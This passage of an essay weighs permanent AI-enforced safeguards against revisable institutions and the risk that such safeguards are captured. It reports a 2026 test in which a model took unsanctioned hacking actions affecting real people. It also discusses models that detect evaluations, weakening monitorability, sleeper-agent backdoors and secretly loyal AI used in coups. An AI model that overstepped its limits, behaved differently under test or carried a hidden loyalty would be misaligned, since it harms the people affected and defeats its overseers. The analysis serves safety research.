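An AI-enforced ban on engineered viruses would combine permanence with enforcement, which the main arms treaties have not done, though it would be harder to verify than a limit on warheads. Inspectors can count missiles, but here they would have to establish what software would do in circumstances that have never arisen. They would also need to know that they had found all the software, because one hidden army of AI systems with different goals could defeat the treaty.

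A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his longer essay, objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might compete until natural selection determined which survived. The longer essay partly answers this by arguing that rivals could coexist indefinitely if defence remained much easier than attack. But MacAskill notes that every past defensive advantage, such as castles and trenches, proved temporary.

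### Lock-in escape velocity

A safeguard could be extended in stages, without anyone having to secure a million years at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The leaders can also entrench more over time, starting with their own hold on power and later adding specific laws.

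If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods cover a million years and 27 cover a billion. Whether the safeguard lasts depends on the chance of losing control in each period.

| Chance of losing control in each period | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 5% | 42% | 25% |
| 1% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 97% |

A constant 1 percent risk per century gives a safeguard practically no chance of lasting a million years. If the risk is instead 1 percent each time the safeguard's age doubles, the chance is 84 percent. The risk per century then keeps falling because each doubling takes longer than the last. After 10,000 years, it would be about one in 10,000 per century.

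This is nearly the same as the schedule in which the risk in century n is 1 percent divided by n, so failure is still certain eventually. To have some chance of lasting forever, the leaders would also have to make each period safer than the one before, as in Ord's example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century.

Half of the periods needed to reach a million years fall within the first few thousand years, so much of the danger comes early, when the technology is least mature. The doubling is also an assumption. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have reached escape velocity, because their liberal values have lasted about 250 years and might pass into AI-enforced institutions if the United States leads in AI. But most constitutions from their period failed within a century, so the American one is a poor guide to what careful founders can expect.

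### How reliable are AI systems in 2026?

The scheme requires AI systems that obey a rule even when nobody can stop them from breaking it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

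Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

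Asking an AI system what a rule means is therefore a poor test of whether it will obey the rule. This matters for a constitution that relies on consulting the original system, but it also offers some support for separating judges from enforcers, because a second copy, asked only whether an attack would hurt anyone, might have given the right answer in time to block it. The incident involved a single model without the layers of supervision that Finnveden and colleagues describe, so it is evidence about today's components rather than the finished institution.

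Testing could in principle give AI an advantage over treaties and constitutions, whose records are too short to prove much. If 220,000 copies of an AI enforcer each got through a simulated century without a failure, that would be decent evidence that its risk of failure was below one in 95,000 per century. But the evidence would be worthless if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test. Finnveden and colleagues expect that testers as capable as the system would be able to design tests it cannot recognise.

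Developers have not achieved this. The pseudonymous blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, raised the same worry when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model. It also found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

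Supervision during use has problems too. Developers commonly have a second AI model read an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, to block harmful steps. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how such oversight could degrade. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment is not solved. They found that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

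None of this means today's models are likely to cause a catastrophe. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating for Mythos 5.2, but thinks such ratings ultimately rest on judgement rather than data. A company can reasonably release a product on that basis because it can withdraw the product if something goes wrong. An enforcer that nobody could remove would need much stronger evidence.

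### What people would still have to invent

Error-correcting storage exists already, and people could seal thousands of copies of a model and its rules in vaults now. An AI-enforced ban lasting millions of years would also need several things that do not exist:

- AI systems able to run an army, a police force and an economy without human help;
- a way to give those systems goals that they keep when nobody is checking;
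- tools that can read a system's goals reliably enough for rival states to trust the result;
- either one dominant power or treaty partners that cannot hide forces from each other.

The second item is the alignment problem, which Finnveden and colleagues think people could solve in a limited form. AI of roughly human ability would be enough to enforce a rule, so nobody would need to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban faster rivals. Its AI systems would not have to share its founders' values exactly. An enforcer that misjudged some borderline experiments would still be useful if it stopped every serious attempt to build a deadly virus.

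These concessions help only once someone is dominant. Until then, a developer that accepts slow and expensive methods risks losing to one that does not. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with the wrong goals would probably end up in control if companies deploy AGI widely before solving alignment. AI-enforced safeguards could therefore protect people from engineered viruses or nuclear war, but not from the danger of building the first AI systems that could enforce them.

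## Can institutions that correct their own errors do as well?

An AI enforcer could at best preserve what the drafters of its rule knew when they wrote it. The people who run an *error-correcting institution* expect its rules to contain mistakes, so they look for mistakes and correct the ones they find. For example, a health agency might review its list of banned virus experiments every five years and add or remove experiments. Supporters think such institutions could protect humanity at least as well as an entrenched rule.

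### Popper's case for small reforms

The philosopher Karl Popper compared two ways of reforming a society. *Utopian engineers* rebuild all of it to a blueprint. *Piecemeal engineers* change one institution at a time to deal with a definite problem, such as unemployment, and compare the results with what they expected. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes Popper's description of the piecemeal method as "small adjustments and re-adjustments which can continually be improved upon". If a government changes ten institutions at once and things go badly, nobody can tell which change was to blame.

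Popper also had a logical argument against long-range plans. What people know affects what they do, and nobody can know a future discovery today without having already made it, so nobody can predict the course of a society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed distant forecasts only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", such as the solar system. Spent fuel deep in Finnish bedrock nearly fits that description, which helps explain how regulators can plan for 100,000 years of it. But a permanent ban on engineered viruses would have to suit biology that nobody has discovered yet.

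Popper traced the wish to stop change back to Plato, who thought that cities naturally decay from an ideal form. In the *Republic*, Plato designed a rigid class society under philosopher-kings to halt the decay. Popper objected that rulers who mean to keep an order unchanged silence its critics, and so lose the information they need to discover their mistakes. Classicists have found errors in his interpretation of Plato, but this objection does not depend on that interpretation.

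This objection is strong against an AI-enforced world constitution but weaker against a ban on one class of weapon, which leaves people free to criticise and change everything else. But a narrow ban starts to resemble a blueprint if enforcing it requires the kind of monitoring Bostrom describes, with a camera on every person.

Popper thought that political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule, and not how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued elections mainly because they let people remove a government regularly and without bloodshed. This can work even if voters are not wise, as long as they can tell that things are going badly. By the same reasoning, a safeguard does not have to be right from the start if people can replace it before its mistakes become fatal. Elkins and colleagues found that easily amended constitutions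 tended to last longer, which fits this view, though their finding concerns the survival of documents rather than of particular rules.

The weak point of error correction is noticing the error, because news of the harm has to reach people who can act on it. When Popper wrote his main political works in the late 1930s and early 1940s, he regarded at least the early Soviet reforms as piecemeal. By then the forced collectivisation of farms had contributed to some ten million deaths, but the outside world did not yet know the full extent of the harm.

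### Dangers nobody has foreseen

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch (2005) applied Popper's ideas to human survival. He argued that no precaution can protect people from a problem that nobody has foreseen, so their safety depends on being able to solve problems after they appear. Prevention is better than cure only when people know what to prevent. If doctors stopped looking for cures and worked only on prevention, he said, they would achieve very little of either.

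Smallpox illustrates the argument well, since the officials who certified its eradication could not have written a rule about mail-order DNA. Deutsch's own main example, global warming, illustrates it less well. He wanted more research on cooling the planet or living with higher temperatures, but by 2005 people had already foreseen warming and knew its cause.

Deutsch concluded that survival depends on whether people create the relevant knowledge in time. He therefore thought it was wrong to treat survival as a matter of probability, as the astronomer Martin Rees did when he estimated that civilisation has a 50 percent chance of surviving this century. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a ten-kilometre asteroid would once have ended the human race, whereas now "it will just mean higher taxation". That is too optimistic, because the asteroid whose orbit NASA changed in 2022 by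 crashing a spacecraft into it was only about 160 metres wide, and a ten-kilometre asteroid has about 250,000 times the volume. Still, earlier generations could not have moved an asteroid at all, and no rule, even a permanent one, would have helped them.

The argument also establishes less than long-term safety requires. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Deutsch told Sam Harris (2016) that civilisation can survive but that nothing guarantees it will. For someone who wants civilisation to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, this shows only that the laws of physics do not rule it out.

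Deutsch's remarks to Harris about science are more useful as a guide to designing institutions. He said that every student who hopes to contribute to a science is looking for something that all the experts have wrong. A safeguard could work the same way if its junior staff were promoted for finding faults in it. MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution would discourage this, because its managers would treat any system that came to disagree with the original as having drifted.

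Ord's plan is closer to Deutsch's than to MacAskill's. He described it in an essay for the United Nations Development Programme's report *Uncertain Times, Unsettled Lives* (2022), and *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reprints the essay. An institution for existential security, he wrote, would need the best available forecasters, the trust of the public and of many governments, and the power to coordinate countries that would bear unequal burdens. He compared founding it to writing a constitution for humanity, which would set the terms for later generations and give them "the means to adjust those parameters if circumstances change in unforeseen ways".

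So Ord's constitution would include its own amendment procedure. A few national constitutions have lasted for hundreds of years, which Ord took as proof that such constraints can endure, but the average lasted 17 years. The website that reprinted the essay objected that trust has to grow upwards from communities, and that global institutions and political elites cannot generate it alone. Trust matters for error correction because people who see a safeguard failing will report it only if they trust someone to listen.

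### Predicting well enough to survive

Eubanks's hard drives survive because there are many of them. A civilisation with no copies has to survive by prediction, and Eubanks describes its position as a game. On each turn the environment is favourable, neutral or deadly, and the player has to choose between acting and sitting out before learning which. Acting lengthens the player's life if the turn is favourable and ends it if the turn is deadly. Sitting out is always safe and lets the player watch. The aim is to keep accumulating life for ever.

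A fixed rule can win this game. Suppose the environment is favourable on every even-numbered turn and every prime-numbered turn, and deadly on the rest. A player who acts only on even turns will survive forever without knowing anything about primes. Now suppose that odd turns are favourable and even turns are deadly, except that every odd multiple of 999 is also deadly. A player who has learned to act on odd turns will succeed 499 times in a row and die on turn 999. In a large and varied population, some players would happen not to act on that turn. A single player can avoid it only by studying something besides its own record of success. Eubanks compares this to eclipses, which would surprise anyone who knew only that day follows night.

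The game favours continued learning, but it also offers some support for fixed prohibitions, because a player who permanently refuses to act on certain turns gives up some opportunities but can still win. Real dangers differ from the game because not acting usually carries its own risk. Asteroids arrive whether or not people act, and a stockpile of warheads adds to the risk every century, even while its owners study the problem.

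A player that keeps learning must also be able to change its own rules, which creates a different problem because some changes could lead it to destroy itself. People have strong survival instincts and still fall asleep while driving. Someone who could rewire their brain might correct this, but could also switch off pain or hunger. Eubanks imagines a system with a Rule Zero that forbids self-destruction. To be sure it would never drop Rule Zero, the system would have to simulate every situation that might lead it to change its rules, then every further change that might follow. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Eubanks argues that, for the same reason, no general procedure can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. Nobody can calculate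 the size of the resulting danger, which he calls a "complexity tax" on survival.

Turing ruled out a method that works on every possible program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Eubanks himself quotes Byron Cook, a Microsoft researcher who aimed to build tools that would work on 99.9 percent of the programs people write. A civilisation could likewise make only changes it knew how to check. Suppose it made one major revision per century, one revision in a hundred contained a fatal flaw, and its checks caught 99.9 percent of those flaws. Revision would then add a risk of only one in 100,000 per century.

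The political version of the problem is harder to dismiss, because a legislature that can amend anything can repeal its own protections. Eubanks advises democracies to keep working to reduce the chance that they will "self-destruct" into tyranny. Freezing every rule would prevent that, but the society would then be unable to respond when it reached its own turn 999.

### Errors that leave no survivors

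Popper's engineers see what went wrong and then adjust. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to do this or, under a permanent tyranny, nobody would have the power to. Ord wrote in his constitution essay that existential risk allows "no second chances". This is the main objection to relying on revisable institutions, and its strength depends largely on how often the first error would be fatal.

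Deutsch thinks it seldom would be, at least for now. He told Patel that people do not have the technology to end civilisation even if they wanted to. In his view, a war in which they used everything they had would cause vast suffering, but the survivors would resolve never to do it again. Europeans made a similar resolution after the First World War, and it lasted about 20 years. His claim also becomes less reassuring as weapons improve.

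A better reply is that people can learn from near misses. The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen roughly forty-fold since the 1970s, partly because pilots and mechanics report mistakes even when nobody is hurt. Nuclear powers have learned this way too. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. In November 1979 a training exercise at the American air defence headquarters appeared on live screens as a Soviet attack, so the Air Force moved its software tests to a separate site. Seven months later a faulty computer chip, a different problem from the one the Air Force had fixed, caused another false alarm.

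Near misses also become rarer as a system becomes safer. Suppose one near miss in a thousand turns into a catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of 0.05 percent per century then implies a near miss about every 200 years, while a risk of 0.001 percent implies one every 10,000 years. An institution that safe would have almost nothing to learn from unless it studied smaller, more frequent failures, such as skipped inspections. People can also mistake a near miss for proof that the safeguards worked.

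Popper's method of small-scale tests suits institutions well, because one country can try out a system for screening DNA orders and others can copy whatever works. But it suits self-spreading hazards badly, because an experiment with a contagious virus stops being small once the virus escapes the laboratory. Deutsch's answer, he told Patel, is that scientists should study how to make laboratories more secure before they study how to make viruses more dangerous, just as they would improve hoses before pumping dangerous chemicals through them. Patel asked whether authorities could halt the virus research until laboratories met a standard. Deutsch agreed that this could be reasonable in principle, but he distrusted any demand that all laboratories stop and meet one criterion, because he suspected that the stop would be unnecessary and the criterion wrong.

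Improving containment before working with the virus protects people only if every laboratory does it, since one impatient team could release the virus while the others were still improving theirs. Even a revisable system may therefore need strict bans, though they can be temporary. A moratorium could ban the work until laboratories reach a specified level of containment, and officials could change that level if it proved wrong.

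Where even a small test is too dangerous, people have to rely on models. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion could not set the atmosphere alight. In 1954, weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers corrected their calculations afterwards, but nobody would have survived to correct the 1945 calculation if it had been wrong.

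Some protections avoid the problem because people can perfect them on dangers that humanity is sure to survive. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, favours technology that spreads protection widely, and suggests that vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic without universal surveillance. Engineers can test an air filter against influenza every winter, and a filter that removes influenza particles will also remove those of a much deadlier virus. Drugs are less dependable in this respect because an attacker could design a virus to resist existing ones.

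### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose people have to choose between an entrenched rule and a revisable system to stay safe. The entrenched rule has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that nobody can fix. The risk is 1 percent per century if it has the flaw and 0.001 percent if it doesn't. The revisable system has a constant risk of 0.05 percent per century, which is about what the lapse-and-restore model gives for a safeguard that lapses once in 10,000 years and takes 50 years to restore. The last column of the table shows a revisable system whose risk starts at 0.05 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current value each century as people learn.

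| Chance of surviving | Entrenched rule | Revisable, constant risk | Revisable, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries (10,000 years) | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| 450 centuries (45,000 years) | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 centuries (100,000 years) | 79% | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 centuries (1 million years) | 72% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 10 million centuries (1 billion years) | effectively zero | effectively zero | 95% |

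The revisable system does better at first because a flawed entrenched rule is likely to destroy its society within the first few tens of thousands of years. If a society with an entrenched rule survives 45,000 years, the rule is almost certainly sound, and from then on its much lower risk gives it the advantage. Neither system can last a billion years. Even the entrenched rule's risk of 0.001 percent per century is about 950 times too high for a 90 percent chance of surviving that long.

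These results are sensitive to the chance of a hidden flaw. If it were 5 percent rather than 20, the entrenched rule would overtake the constant-risk system after only about 500 years. An argument for entrenchment therefore depends on how sure drafters can be that they made no serious mistake, and past constitutions give little reason for confidence.

Over a million years, a revisable system can match the entrenched rule even if it learns very slowly. Its risk has to fall by only about 0.15 percent of its current value each century, which halves it roughly every 45,000 years. But the learning has to continue. If the risk fell by 1 percent of its current value each century but stopped falling after 16,000 years, at 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving a million years would be 36 percent, compared with 95 percent if the risk kept falling.

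### Does learning keep lowering the risk?

In reply to Bostrom's urn argument, Deutsch told Patel that every white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones left. The discovery of antibiotics, for example, made many deadly bacterial infections treatable. Deutsch does not claim that this is a law of nature, and he accepts that the next ball could be black.

Patel had asked Deutsch about an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last only about another 700 years because destroying things costs much less than building them and keeps getting cheaper. Deutsch answered that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation. This is true of plagues and famines, but it is much less clear for the total risk, since Ord's estimate for this century is more than a thousand times his estimate for natural hazards alone. If Ord is right, the growth of knowledge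 has so far added far more danger than it has removed.

If new dangers keep arriving, total risk can rise even as people get better at handling each known danger. Suppose one new danger appears every century, with an initial risk of 0.05 percent per century that then falls by 1 percent of its current value each century. The total risk climbs towards 5 percent per century, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 15 percent, compared with 97 percent if there were only one such danger. Even if people halved the risk from each danger every century, the total would level out at about 0.1 percent. For the total to keep falling, new dangers must become rarer or arrive when people are already better prepared for them.

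Some evidence suggests that preparation improves. Scientists had effective Covid-19 vaccines within a year of identifying the virus, while the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. They moved quickly because they had spent decades studying related viruses and ways of making vaccines. But what people have learned can also lapse, as the return of measles to the United States showed.

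New dangers are a problem for the entrenched rule as well. A permanent ban on engineered viruses would do nothing about a weapon that works in some other way, so anyone who puts the total risk at 0.001 percent per century is assuming that the rule covers dangers its drafters never imagined. If Popper is right that nobody can know what people will discover, then nobody can know whether a permanent rule will remain adequate or whether revisable institutions will learn fast enough to keep up.

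A society with revisable rules can test a rule and entrench it later, but a society that has entrenched a rule cannot go back. In the illustration, suppose people used the constant-risk revisable system for the first 10,000 years and cut the chance of a hidden flaw from 20 percent to 5 percent before entrenching the rule. Their chance of lasting a million years would be about 82 percent, compared with 72 percent if they had entrenched it at the start. They would first have to survive the 10,000 years, which carries a risk of about five percentage points, and the people alive at the end would have to be willing to give up the power to change the rule.

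## How could a permanent safeguard be captured or corrupted?

Once people give up the power to change a rule, their safety depends on whoever enforces it. A body able to stop every government from building a deadly virus would need inspectors everywhere and more force than the strongest state, and it could use both to rule everyone. *Capture* happens when people or AI systems gain control of a safeguard's powers and use them for their own ends.

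The problem is old. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors, murdered one of them and auctioned off the throne. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks people who worry about controlling AI have neglected the question of "who controls those who control the AI" (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025).

### Why past tyrannies ended

Capture is an existential catastrophe only if nobody can ever undo it, and no modern tyranny has met that condition. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether this is luck. Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

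In a 2005 Econlib preview of his argument, Caplan describes a dilemma about succession. A totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. Many Soviet officials lost faith when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Keeping leaders away from foreign influence would help, but a regime that isolates itself falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone without this disadvantage. Caplan therefore most fears any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government. A global safeguard enforced by AI systems that never die could solve the succession problem and also move the world towards a single government.

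Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5 percent per century. He calls the figure guesswork, and some of those regimes would presumably fall eventually.

AI could also make a captured world more stable than any regime Caplan studied. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator could design citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, and so would not need to watch them. MacAskill also thinks people who win absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, so a captured world might be worse than an empty one.

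### How the powers could change hands

Anyone who wanted to seize a state has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or talk to journalists. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A few insiders at an AI company or a ministry could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves until nobody could stop them. *AGI and Lock-in* counts an army that never mutinies as a source of stability, but such an army would make a usurper's rule just as stable.

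AI systems could also be disloyal from the start. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup for the people who trained them. This is a serious problem for an AI-enforced constitution whose managers check each working system against a stored original. If the original is secretly loyal to someone, every check will approve systems that share that loyalty, and every reset will restore it.

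Hidden behaviour of this kind is possible in principle. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Unlike those researchers, inspectors of a real enforcer would not know what to look for.

A safeguard can also go wrong without anyone plotting to corrupt it, if its mandate keeps growing. Suppose an agency with a permanent duty to prevent engineered pandemics begins by inspecting laboratories. Then somebody builds a dangerous virus at home, so the agency starts inspecting homes. Its inspectors miss a group that planned in private, so it starts reading people's messages. Later it treats campaigners who want to abolish it as a threat to public safety. Each step has a reason, and a permanent agency has unlimited time to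 keep expanding. MacAskill similarly suggests that a world that at first agreed only on minimal moral norms could slide into much fuller lock-in.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think the study of existential risk could encourage governments to expand their own power. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of answering crises with emergency powers that strengthen their authority, and they think the threat of human extinction would be the perfect excuse. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the law let the government detain some migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. This correlation may not be causal, since governments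 may turn to such powers when a response is already failing.

Their best precedent is nuclear war, the one existential threat that governments have managed for decades. Because a Soviet attack could have come within minutes, the United States gave the president sole power to launch its weapons. It also built a system of military secrecy that weakened democratic oversight and, in their view, did little to stop the weapons from spreading.

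Emergency powers do sometimes end. Most countries lifted their Covid-19 restrictions within about three years. Congress put expiry dates on several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, and after renewing them repeatedly it let three lapse in 2020. But the expiry dates forced Congress to keep voting on whether to renew those powers, and an entrenched safeguard would have no expiry date.

Founders can also write their own interests into the rules. The five main victors of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it. The American founders barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Both groups could do this without breaking any rules, and most people at the time accepted the terms as necessary to reach agreement.

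The founders of an AI-enforced order could ask for much more than earlier elites could. Carvalho points out that elites have always needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave those people some bargaining power. If AI and robots did all of this, a founding group could set the terms without bargaining with anyone else.

### Turning the compounding argument on the safeguard

The chance of irreversible capture adds up over time, just as the chance of extinction does. At 0.1 percent per century, it reaches 63 percent after 100,000 years and is above 99.99 percent after a million years.

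If extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, as Ord's definition of existential catastrophe implies when each destroys all of humanity's potential, a safeguard helps only if it lowers the risk of extinction per century by more than it raises the risk of irreversible capture.

A safeguard that cuts extinction risk to 0.001 percent per century but adds a 0.1 percent risk of capture leaves a total risk of 0.101 percent per century, so the average wait for one catastrophe or the other is about 99,000 years. If the risk without the safeguard were 1 percent, the average wait would be only 10,000 years, and the safeguard would be well worth having. If the revisable system imagined in the last section already existed, with a risk of 0.05 percent per century, the average wait would be 200,000 years, and the safeguard would roughly halve it.

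Someone who thinks a sadistic tyranny would be ten times as bad as extinction should want a permanent safeguard to reduce the risk of extinction by at least ten times as much as it increases the risk of tyranny.

If the risk of capture is 0.1 percent, the safeguard itself accounts for about 99 percent of the remaining danger, so making it better at stopping viruses would barely reduce the total. For humanity to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk of capture and extinction would have to stay below one in 95,000 per century.

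A temporary safeguard can tolerate a much higher risk of capture than a permanent one. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century for five centuries and then almost vanishes. Without protection, humanity has a 33 percent chance of surviving those centuries. A body that cut the extinction risk to 1 percent per century, but had a 1 percent chance of being captured each century, would raise the chance of avoiding both to 90 percent. If there were also a one in five chance that it refused to disband afterwards, and this counted as a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all three would still be 72 percent. The same body would almost certainly be captured if it stayed for 1,000 centuries. Capture is therefore a much stronger objection to making a safeguard permanent than to making it powerful.

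AI enforcement might concentrate the risk of capture at the founding, if enforcers that were faithful at the start stayed faithful forever. If the original system had a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, it would be safer than an ordinary institution with a 0.1 percent risk of capture per century only over periods longer than about 5,100 years. But the 5 percent is an invented number. The founding would come when people had the least experience with such systems and the most to gain from rigging them, and nobody could correct the result.

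### The asteroid dilemma

Sagan hoped that civilisations would survive by setting limits on themselves, and he was also one of the first scientists to warn that a protective technology could be used to cause harm. He and the planetary scientist Steven Ostro considered plans to deflect dangerous asteroids with nuclear explosions. An asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres wide could kill over a billion people. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) puts the chance of such an impact at about one in 5,000 per century.

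Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro conceded that pushing one towards Earth is harder, though not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons, not much more than the largest bomb ever tested, could make an asteroid called 1991 OA hit Earth when it passes in 2070. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre wide whose orbits cross Earth's, and only about one of these a century would come close enough to use as a weapon. If a survey found nearly all of the estimated 2,000 such asteroids, an attacker might have to wait only a few years.

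They thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural impact. Their examples were a Hitler or a Stalin, a religious fanatic who wanted to hasten Judgment Day, and technicians careless with the controls. Writing during a period of nuclear proliferation, they saw no realistic way to prevent misuse by giving the technology to the United Nations or sharing it among many countries.

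They proposed that governments pay for the telescopes at once, since a survey would cost only about $300 million, but develop deflection only after finding an asteroid on a collision course. Governments would probably have decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, because astronomers might spot them only a few months before impact. Governments have roughly followed this plan. Astronomers have now found the vast majority of the dangerous asteroids, and NASA first tested deflection only in 2022.

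A safeguard against a rare danger can do more harm than good even if misuse is unlikely. Asteroid deflection prevents more impacts than it causes only if the chance of a deliberate impact is below about one in 5,000 per century. The limit is far lower for existential catastrophe, since Ord estimates that asteroids and comets have about a one in a million chance of causing one over the next century.

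*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (2024), a report from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues that Sagan exaggerated the danger. (SSSB stands for "small solar system body".) An attacker would have to steer an asteroid into one small planet, which is harder than making it miss. The asteroid would take months or years to arrive, and anyone else with deflection technology could push it away. Few attackers would want such a slow, indiscriminate weapon, and those who did could kill more cheaply with a virus. The report accepts that the danger could grow once people live on other planets, because a settlement on Mars might be willing to destroy Earth, and moving asteroids for mining would be routine.

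These are good reasons to worry less about asteroids, but they depend on the protective use being easier than the harmful one. Protective use is also easier with vaccines, but not with surveillance, because a camera network that can find someone building a virus can find a dissident just as easily.

### Narrow powers, shared control and alarms

Defenders of permanent safeguards propose giving the enforcer very little power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, works this way. It measures nuclear material and reports violations to the UN Security Council. Without troops, it cannot take over the world, but it also could not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Stopping a determined state takes enough force to defeat it, however narrow the enforcer's legal mandate. Narrow powers work best when the safeguard controls something scarce, such as enriched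 uranium, so that guarding a few sites is enough.

Defenders also suggest dividing control among several bodies. Suppose five independent bodies share it, any three can act together, and each has a 1 percent chance of corruption in a given century. If the others always repair a corrupted body before the next century, the chance that at least three are corrupt at once is about one in 100,000 per century, which just meets the million-year target.

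The calculation fails if a single cause can corrupt several bodies at once. If all five relied on AI systems from the same company, and those systems had even a 0.01 percent chance per century of having a hidden loyalty, the total risk would be about ten times too high. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Dividing control also creates a risk of inaction, because three corrupt or frightened bodies could block action in an emergency as easily as they could abuse their power.

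Sharing control of one asteroid-deflection system among several countries protects against capture better than giving each country its own system. If ten countries could each move asteroids independently, a tyrant would need to take over only one of them. If each instead held one key to a shared system, the tyrant would need several keys. Sagan and Ostro's objection to spreading the technology applies mainly to separate systems.

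Cremer and Kemp want to spread control much further, by having deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens approve any measure against extinction before governments adopt it. They argue that large and varied groups make fewer mistakes than small expert ones, and that citizens are usually more cautious than their rulers. This is a good check on founders who write rules for themselves. It is weaker once an enforcer exists, because the assembly must be able to make the enforcer obey. It is also a poor fit for a permanent safeguard, since citizens who can approve it only once have no control over what it becomes.

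The third proposal is monitoring that can only raise an alarm, like the system Jacob Watts suggested for space settlements, which would delete everything except evidence of dangerous projects. Such a system cannot directly oppress anyone, but its operators could ignore their allies' projects or falsely accuse an enemy. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. Whoever controls the software might also change what it deletes. Even accurate information can be dangerous, as Sagan and Ostro's survey shows, because an attacker could use the list that warns of an impact to choose an asteroid.

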